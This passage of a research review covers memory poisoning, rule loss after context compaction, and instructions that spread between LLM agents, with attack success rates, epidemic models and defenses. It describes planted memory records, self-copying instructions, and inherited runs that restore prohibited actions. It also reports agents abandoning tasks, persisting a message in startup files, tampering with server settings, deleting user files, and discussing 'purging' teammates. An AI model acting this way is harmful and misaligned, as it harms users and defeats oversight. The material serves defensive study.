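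*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that are harder to spot as the software saves them. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases and covers ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5. Some cases use a single, openly false record. In others, the attacker spreads the content over several records that look harmless separately, or plants a record that matters only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

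Without defenses, planted records changed the models' answers to the attacker's version in 62.6% of cases on average, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The rate was 45.4% for single records, 51.7% for split ones and 76.7% for dormant ones. Records that came from tools or other agents did more damage than records from user messages. The instruction hierarchy would produce the opposite order, so these systems apparently don't preserve its ranking when they store records.

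Gao and colleagues also removed the planted records and ran the corrupted cases again. The correct answer returned in 95.7% of cases with a single record, 88.9% with split records and 92.2% with dormant ones, which is good evidence that the records caused the errors. For split records, they measured how far two fragments depend on each other:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the reply when they remove one fragment, and Δ₁₂ is the change when they remove both. If the attack needs both fragments, removing either one is enough to restore the correct answer. Each Δ is then 1, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the fragments act independently, their effects add up and Ω is zero. The measured average was 0.176, so the fragments did work partly in combination.

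The corrupted answers mostly repeat false facts or follow planted preferences and instructions, so this study too is weak evidence of resurfacing.

### Records that copy themselves

How long a planted instruction lasts depends on the memory system. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added one malicious instruction to a tool output in the first session and tracked it through the later sessions. They also repeated the test with the instruction's wording tuned to each system.

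| Memory system | Runs in which the system saved the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Later tasks in which it obeyed the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

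Mem0 reduces each session to short facts, which may be why it lost the instruction more often. Graphiti kept the instruction but usually retrieved only relations between people and things. In one run the researchers inspected, those relations did not include it.

When an agent obeys the instruction, it writes new text about having done so, and the memory system may save that text too. With the tuned attack on A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction received a copy that the system had written after the first session, usually along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like established practice. The outsider's instruction is then part of the agent's own history, much like the records of past misconduct in experiments on long runs.

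Ordinary memories weakened the attack. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed different kinds of tasks, agents obeyed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, 45% of the runs still included at least one task in which the agent obeyed. In all of these results, the agent is obeying a planted command over time. *MemoryDojo* does not test any defenses.

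### Summaries that drop the rules

Memory can also change an agent's behavior by leaving something out. After compaction, the summary may keep the task but omit a rule the agent had been following.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often seven models broke a rule after their context was compacted, using nine tasks. In each task, the context contained a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never received the rule, they did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs.

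Several comparisons show that the missing rule matters more than the shorter context. Across five models, including runs in which an attacker interfered with the summary, the models broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen deleted it from a summary and in none when he put it back. GLM's good record came from its own summaries, since it broke the rules in 53% of runs when given summaries by DeepSeek.

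*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no violations when the summary kept the constraints and a violation rate of 87% when it omitted them. Such omissions also seem to happen in real use. In records of actual coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

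Little of this is trained-out behavior resurfacing, because the refusals that models learned in training mostly survived compaction. Five of Chen's tasks used rules specific to an organization. For example, nothing in training stops a model from emailing an outside lawyer, so the behavior appeared after compaction removed the rule against it. Violations on these five tasks rose by 50 percentage points. The other four tasks involved conduct that models often refuse without being told to, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Violations on those rose by only 6 points, or 5 violations in 84 runs (21 per task), all of which involved deleting production data or accessing a secret key.

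Chen set tight limits on summary length, which made omissions more likely. As he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Companies that allow longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to protect a rule is to keep it out of the summary. Chen's software stored the rules separately and put them back after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Rules in the system message didn't need this, because the software never summarized that message. The summary instructions can also ask for the rules explicitly. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares instructions that request the user's constraints with a more general set from Anthropic that asks for the current state, the next steps and lessons learned.

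For planted records, the software has to do the opposite and keep text out. Gao and colleagues compared twelve defenses. The table shows four of them, with the share of answers that planted records corrupted and the accuracy without planted records.

| Defense | Accuracy without planted records | Single record | Split records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
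| Favor reliable sources when retrieving | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check consistency before saving | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a model judge each record before saving | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combine several checks | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checks before saving work best when a single record is already suspicious on its own. A dormant record or one fragment of a split attack may look harmless at that stage. The losses in accuracy look small, but a consistency check could also reject a true update that contradicts an older record, such as a real change in a library's hours, and these accuracy figures may not reflect such errors. A filter that blocked text with unusual wording reduced accuracy much more, to 61.3%, and still let 58.6% of the attacks through.

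Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop models from saving planted records by changing their instructions. A plain warning lowered the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved records about conversation from 99.8% to 94.6%. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a strict reminder lowered it to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.8%. A warning refined by automated search held Kimi-K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the attacker adapted to the warning. Models given either kind of warning still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

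Recording where each memory came from would help both when software saves a memory and when it retrieves one. The software could refuse to save a web page's statement as the user's preference, and could later return that statement under the tool tag with its source attached. Retrieval by source reliability reduced the success of split attacks by two thirds but barely affected the other two kinds of attack, which suggests that this approach has limits. A source label also helps only if the model takes it into account, and models often rely on style more than on tags.

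Checks made when the agent reads its memory can catch a record that has become harmful in its new setting. The simplest check is a reminder that memories are only for reference. For Shao and colleagues' coding agent, this raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The agent solved 30 of 50 programming problems both with and without the reminder. In Liu and colleagues' tests of rewarded shortcuts, a safety reminder helped some models a great deal and others not at all.

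Deleting old records after a set time would limit how long a planted record could influence an agent, but none of these studies tested this, and Gao and colleagues leave it to future work. *MemoryDojo* provides some indirect evidence from its longer runs, in which the planted instruction lost influence over time in four of the systems. Deletion would matter most for memory like Letta's core block, which stays in every session's context. Agents using Letta still obeyed the instruction in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions.

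Removing records by age alone would also delete useful experience. Shao and colleagues' agent solved only 23 of the 50 problems before it had any memory. The software would eventually delete the user's standing rules too, so it would need to exempt them, as Chen's does during compaction. An exemption is safe only if the software can identify who wrote each rule. Otherwise, a planted instruction that looked like company policy could be exempted and never expire.

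## Messages from other agents

An agent often reads text that another model wrote. It may give part of a job to helpers and read their reports, or several agents may exchange messages and edit the same files. In each case, one model generates text in its own turn, and software copies that text into another model's context.

The usual role tags don't include one for other agents, so developers have to put text from another agent under an existing tag. In the library example, the question went out as a user message and the answer came back as tool output. When one agent opens a file that another wrote, the contents also arrive as tool output. When an agent takes over another's unfinished run, the software may present the whole record under the assistant tag, as if the new agent had produced it.

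An agent may mistake a message from another agent for its own text more easily than any other outside text, because a model wrote it, often a copy of the same model, and models seem to judge authorship largely by style. But these messages usually also contain a request or an argument. An agent that acts on one may be continuing familiar text, obeying an instruction or responding to reasons, and only the first of these resembles what happens with a forced prefix.

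### Early demonstrations

In 2024, Gu and colleagues demonstrated *Agent Smith*, an attack in which a harmful image spreads between simulated agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the setup. Each agent keeps an album of images. In every round, the software pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair picks an image from its album and asks the other about it. The image then goes into the other agent's album. The attacker alters a single image so that an agent's search keeps selecting it and the model behaves harmfully when shown it, then plants the image in one album.

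The attack in *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, used text that copies itself from one agent to the next. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), cites both attacks as examples of how one compromised agent can become a problem for a whole network.

In Agent Smith, the software stores the image in the receiving agent's album whether or not that agent agrees with anything. The attack therefore shows how fast harmful content can spread, but not whether agents persuade each other.

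### Ideas that spread through a coding team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies spread that depends on agents agreeing with what they receive. It defines a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on.

In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions, took tasks from a common queue, and could write files, run commands and send private messages. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it a cause and a drive to spread that cause, and it could only send messages. The software showed each message to its recipient in a user message, labeled with the sender's name.

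The researchers tested two benign causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, one country's global dominance and AI's dominance over humans. To find effective prompts, they had the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite candidates over several generations and kept those that spread best.

The researchers measured adoption through each agent's memory file. At the end of a run, the software warned the five agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them one last turn to record what mattered to them. An automated judge then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the cause. The researchers had also tried judging whole runs and questioning the agents afterward, but found both methods too noisy.

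The memory file is a reasonable measure, but it doesn't always show whether an agent adopted an idea or only recorded a conversation about it. For example, in the paper, a GPT-5.4 memory file on AI welfare reads partly like notes from a debate.

Benign causes spread among agents built on most of the models. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, which usually wrote nothing about AI welfare in its memory, apparently because it handled the tools poorly. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

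The comparison slightly favors the models that resisted, because the researchers optimized the harmful prompts on Gemini 3 Flash. However, they had first tried to optimize them on Haiku 4.5 and failed every time.

In the runs about AI dominance, some Gemini agents abandoned their coding tasks. They wrote manifestos and scripts to spread the text, and changed a startup file so the message would persist. Serious actions were rare. In one of 20 runs, an agent tried to change the settings of the cloud server it was running on. Agents also discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had both started with ordinary instructions.

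The causes spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest. Most of the spread in the ordinary setup therefore came directly from the first agent, which the researchers had instructed to persuade others.

### A chain of agents that forget each meeting

The second setting tested whether an idea could spread farther. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost their context and kept only their files. One of these files, SOUL.md, held the agent's character and standing goals. The agent could edit it, and the software inserted it into the system prompt at the start of each session. Each newly infected agent then met agents that had never encountered the idea, and the researchers repeated this for up to ten steps.

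Ideas often changed as agents passed them on. A message about American dominance became a claim that agents depend on the Linux software they run on, and an argument for AI rights became a promise to treat the next agent as real. The altered ideas sometimes spread as well as the originals, so a high infection rate does not mean the original goal survived. The most durable prompts asked each agent to copy the text word for word.

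Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four messages that asked for an action: creating a file that advertised an invented cryptocurrency, secretly marking files in a code project, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread through both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents deleted files in response to a message that a previous user had left the machine in a mess. An attempt to make agents leak secrets failed completely on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

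Where an agent saved one of these messages had a large effect on whether it passed the message on:

| Infected agent | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass the message on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, message saved in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, message saved in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

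Of the later agents, 88% had saved the message in SOUL.md. A peer's words from a user message could thus return in the next session as part of the system prompt, which has more authority. The table suggests that this mainly affected the sender. In meetings where the infected agent tried to spread the message, it succeeded about 71% of the time when the text was in SOUL.md and 55% when it was elsewhere.

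Resistance again varied between models, and ability did not fully explain the differences. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the message in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected the idea of AI dominance in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action messages as Haiku 4.5.

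The spread of the messages also depended on how the agents were set up. Agents with no assigned character were easier to infect. Those with coding tasks spread the messages less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on. When the opening prompt described the other agent as a contact from a social network, agents trusted it less and infection rates fell substantially.

This last result suggests that the agents responded to who was speaking as well as to the text itself. If they had merely continued whatever was in their context, the introduction should have affected them less.

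### Style as a means of persuasion

The successful prompts often had an odd, mystical tone, with talk of resonance, continuity and networks of "nodes". Much of this came from Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote them, since it produced similar language before any selection. But the tone also seems to have helped the ideas spread. When the researchers had a model rewrite the coding-team prompts without these themes, the ideas spread less, especially the harmful ones. Rewrites that kept some of the themes usually reduced the spread less.

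Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the tone makes a harmful idea more acceptable, like a mild attempt to bypass safety training. The tone may also move the model away from its usual character. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, they calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with the themes and plain versions. In both models, the direction of this difference was close to characters such as an oracle. In Qwen, the ordinary assistant was among the characters farthest from it.

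Adding this direction to the activations made both models contact other agents more often. But the themed prompts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the message, which would produce the same result.

In the experiments on forged reasoning, the style of outside text made a model treat it as its own conclusions. Here, style may have changed the character the model was playing. Neither effect depends on the quality of the argument, so an agent can adopt a peer's position even when the peer's argument is weak.

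### When spread grows

Suppose that each contact converts an agent with probability *p*, and that each infected agent meets *n* agents that are not yet infected. On average, it infects *n* × *p* of them. The number of new infections tends to grow if this average is above 1, which means that

*n* > 1/*p*.

Papadopoulos and colleagues use *p* = 0.16 only to illustrate their method. At that value, 1/*p* is 6.25. An agent with six contacts infects 0.96 others on average, and an agent with seven infects 1.12. If one agent is infected at the start, the tenth step produces an average of about 0.7 new infections with six contacts per agent and 3.1 with seven.

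These are only averages. Even with seven contacts, the first agent has about a 30% chance (0.84⁷) of infecting no other agent. The rule also assumes that the message stays equally infectious and that agents keep contacting new agents.

The measured rates were much higher than 0.16. Together, the two kinds of later agents in the table average about 50%, so two contacts per agent would be enough to keep the action messages going. These rates are for messages the researchers had selected for their success, in meetings where the other agent often had nothing else to do.

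Recovery raises the number of contacts needed. Wu and colleagues write the average number of new infections from one agent as

*R* = *q* × λ/γ,

where *q* is the probability that a receiving agent adopts the unsafe behavior, λ is the rate at which an infected agent sends text to others, and γ is the rate at which infected agents recover or someone stops them. In an invented example, an infected agent contacts two others an hour and stays infected for two hours, which gives four contacts. If *q* is 0.4, *R* is 1.6 and the problem tends to grow. If a monitor stops each infected agent after one hour, *R* falls to 0.8. One infected agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 infections in total, including itself.

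Rare failures can still start an outbreak when there are many agents. If each decision carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance that an agent begins to misbehave on its own, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Making these failures rarer delays the start of an outbreak but does not change *R*.

For Agent Smith's random pairings, Ma, Yang and Zhang give a similar equation. If *x* is the infected share of the population, the share in the next round is

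*x′* = *x* + ½*ax*(1 − *x*) − *rx*,

where *a* is the chance that an infected agent converts its partner and *r* is the chance of recovery. The factor of ½ reflects the fact that only the agent asking the question passes on an image. Infection grows from a small start if *a* is more than twice *r*, and then levels off at a share of 1 − 2*r*/*a*. With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents end up infected.

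### Spread through ordinary documents

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces and social groups in which each person has a private assistant. The assistants read and write files only when their users ask, and the users pass those files to one another. One file contains a planted instruction for an assistant to remember a goal and include it in everything it writes later.

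In the main experiment, the text also told the assistant to send each new document through a service run by the attacker, which restored the text's full wording. This attack is stronger than one that relies on the models' own copying. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model, then tested it in 36 new settings with 3 to 12 assistants. The table compares a mixture of goals, many of them harmless preferences, with goals that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records.

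| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal, mixed goals | Security-critical goals | Runs with a chain of at least four assistants, mixed goals | Security-critical goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 27% | 24% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 32% | 44% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 83% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 91% | 76% | 39% |

Harmful content spread less well than mostly benign content, as it did in *Mind Viruses*. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference appears mainly in chain length.

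An assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the goal, with rates from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But uninfected assistants encountered one in only 18% to 55% of their reads, depending on the model. The main limit on spread was therefore how often assistants encountered the text.

The researchers also ran each model in three larger groups of 30 assistants, starting with three infected documents. In these 12 runs, assistants infected early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, enough for the infection to grow. Yet 53% of all infected assistants infected no others, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

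These figures are compatible because each infected assistant gets the goal from one source, so the average number of assistants each one infects over a whole outbreak cannot exceed 1. Assistants infected late also have few uninfected ones left to reach. The spread was very uneven, and much of it depended on which documents people happened to share. In one run, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps.

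Without the outside service, the goal spread less. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model in this test, one document fully infected 21% of the assistants, and the planted text reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. The spread usually stopped because an infected assistant left the planted text out of what it wrote. This happened in 32% of documents at the first step and about 65% at the next two.

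These experiments mostly measure whether the assistants obey planted commands. The text for GPT-OSS-120B included a passage imitating a developer message, and the researchers suggest that the text may have worked because of role confusion. Some of the security-critical goals involve behavior that training discourages, but the researchers did not check whether the assistants would have refused the same requests from their users.

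### The same request from a user and from a peer

A peer's message would show resurfacing only if it led an agent to do something the agent refuses to do when a user asks. Wu and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their agents inherit another agent's work instead of receiving a message from it. They wrote 20 scenarios involving subjects such as customer refunds, medical data and software releases. In each one, an agent has tools to inspect the situation, a tool that takes a prohibited action and a tool that resolves the task safely.

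Each model faced every scenario under three conditions: an ordinary task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and an inherited run. To create the inherited runs, the researchers gave the same harmful request to a modified Qwen model that seldom refused. The Qwen model inspected the situation and called the harmful tool, but the record stopped before the call returned a result. The tested model received this record as its own preceding work, followed by the instruction "Continue". Only prohibited actions that the tested model then took itself counted as harm.

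| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited run | Scenarios harmful only when inherited | Scenarios harmful only when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 | 0 |

The two GLM models rarely carried out the direct request, but they often did so when it appeared as unfinished work. This is good evidence that an agent's record can bring back behavior the agent would otherwise avoid. The evidence is weaker for Qwen because it did almost everything users asked. The researchers ran each condition only once per scenario, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. A model that a third-party service labeled GPT-5.5 showed a similar increase, from 4 to 10 harmful runs out of 19, although the service required the pending call to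 appear as ordinary text.

Unlike the direct request, the inherited run contains earlier reasoning, real information from the tools and a harmful call that seems to need finishing. The user also says "Continue", which the model may take as approval. Wu and colleagues list misplaced trust in earlier approval and a tendency to finish the current plan as possible explanations, but their experiment does not separate them.

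A further test cut the record off at different points. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 5% of scenarios when it received about 25% of the text, 20% when it received about 50%, and 5% when it received about 75%, compared with 40% for the full record. All six harmful runs with shortened records came from the 22 records that ended with a complete tool call. The other 38 broke off in reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm with any of the shortened records, but it never completed the task safely, because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

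This differs from an ordinary forced prefix, where even a few opening words can be enough. The models seem to have treated a complete action as a decision already made, rather than simply finishing a broken sentence. Other models treated forged reasoning as a settled conclusion in much the same way.

There is less evidence about actual messages between agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would run a concealed malicious program. Their percentages imply that 17 models ran it when the instruction came directly in a prompt, 15 when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. They conclude that models trust their peers too much, but only one more model complied with a peer than with a direct prompt. The counts also don't show how often each model complied. Because the program was encoded, the models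 could not easily see what it would do, so some may have run it without recognizing it as malicious rather than abandoning a refusal.

A peer's apparent status can affect compliance. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to comply with another agent's unsafe request when that agent had a higher status than they did. This fits obedience better than continuation, since the request came from an agent in both cases. The experiment did not compare requests from agents with requests from a user, and some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

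An agent can give a message more weight because of who seems to have sent it, even when the message contains no order. Soffer (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models wrong answers attributed to other agents or people. The models agreed with these answers more often when the source appeared to belong to their own group, and less often when it appeared to belong to a different one. The groups could be as arbitrary as an invented team. Repeating a wrong answer is an ordinary error, however, and not the return of a suppressed behavior.

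Stronger models may also be vulnerable to requests from people with a plausible connection to the task. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) placed messages in agents' simulated apps in which someone other than the user asked for a change, such as a different password from the one the user had chosen. Across 16 models, these messages caused agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks they had previously completed. In the strongest group of models the loss was 55%, the largest from any of the four problems tested. The agents obeyed the wrong person, but most of the requested changes were ones they would have made for any user.

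The missing experiment would use a request that a model reliably refuses from its user. Researchers would send the same words from a labeled peer, once in a user message and once in a tool output. They would also test a version in which the peer discusses or performs the behavior without requesting it. If the model complied only when the peer made the request, obedience would be the likely explanation. If discussion alone were enough to produce the behavior, the effect would be closer to that of a forced prefix.

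### Warnings, recovery and isolation

Papadopoulos and colleagues protected agents in the chain by adding a short paragraph to SOUL.md, which is included in the system prompt. They warned the agent that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told it not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. Infection with the action messages fell almost to zero. The researchers then tried for 15 generations to evolve messages that could get past the warning on Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one agent.

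The strong effect of a one-paragraph warning is further evidence against simple continuation, because the infectious text was still in the context. But the warning describes the kind of message the researchers used, which has to ask openly for its own repetition. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which agents' preferences shifted through conversations that seemed harmless. A warning about open requests might not help against such conversations.

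Some warned agents resisted and also convinced the infected agent that something had tampered with its SOUL.md, and it rewrote the file. This is the clearest example of one agent interrupting another's failure and helping it recover. Wu and colleagues include recovery in their equations, but their experiment covers a single handoff and does not measure recovery. The runs without harm cannot be used to estimate it, because they include failed attempts and agents that ran out of time.

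Earlier defenses against infections carried by images spread a competing "cure" image, which made the agents respond alike. Ma, Yang and Zhang propose that each agent simulate future conversations while playing several characters, a method that does not depend on agents persuading each other. An infected agent keeps choosing the same image and giving similar harmful replies, whereas a healthy agent chooses varied images. When the software detects an infection, it undoes recent changes to the agent's image album or repeatedly divides the album in half to find the harmful image. In their simulations, this lowered the highest infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%.

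Clearing an agent's memory may not be enough if infected documents remain in use, because the agent can read one again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore recommends checking memories before the software saves them. A classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Blocking access to unknown outside services would stop the stronger version of the attack, but not the version that relies on the models to do the copying.

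Developers can also limit which agents can reach each other, though this is harder than it sounds. Wu and colleagues found that a widely used program for testing coding agents put runs that were meant to be separate on a shared network. The researchers used the program's ordinary tools to pass information from one run to another. Giving each run its own network, or none, closed that path.

Agents have also used unintended channels outside experiments. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, into OpenAI agents that broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers show that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but not that messages led otherwise well-behaved agents to misbehave. The agents may have found the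 board independently or reached similar strategies because they had similar tasks.

Evidence of natural spread is weaker still on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 written to spread themselves. A few accounts wrote most of the posts in each apparent outbreak, and activity usually died down soon after those accounts stopped. When the researchers built a local copy of the network, their usual method did not produce a message that spread. The agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message.
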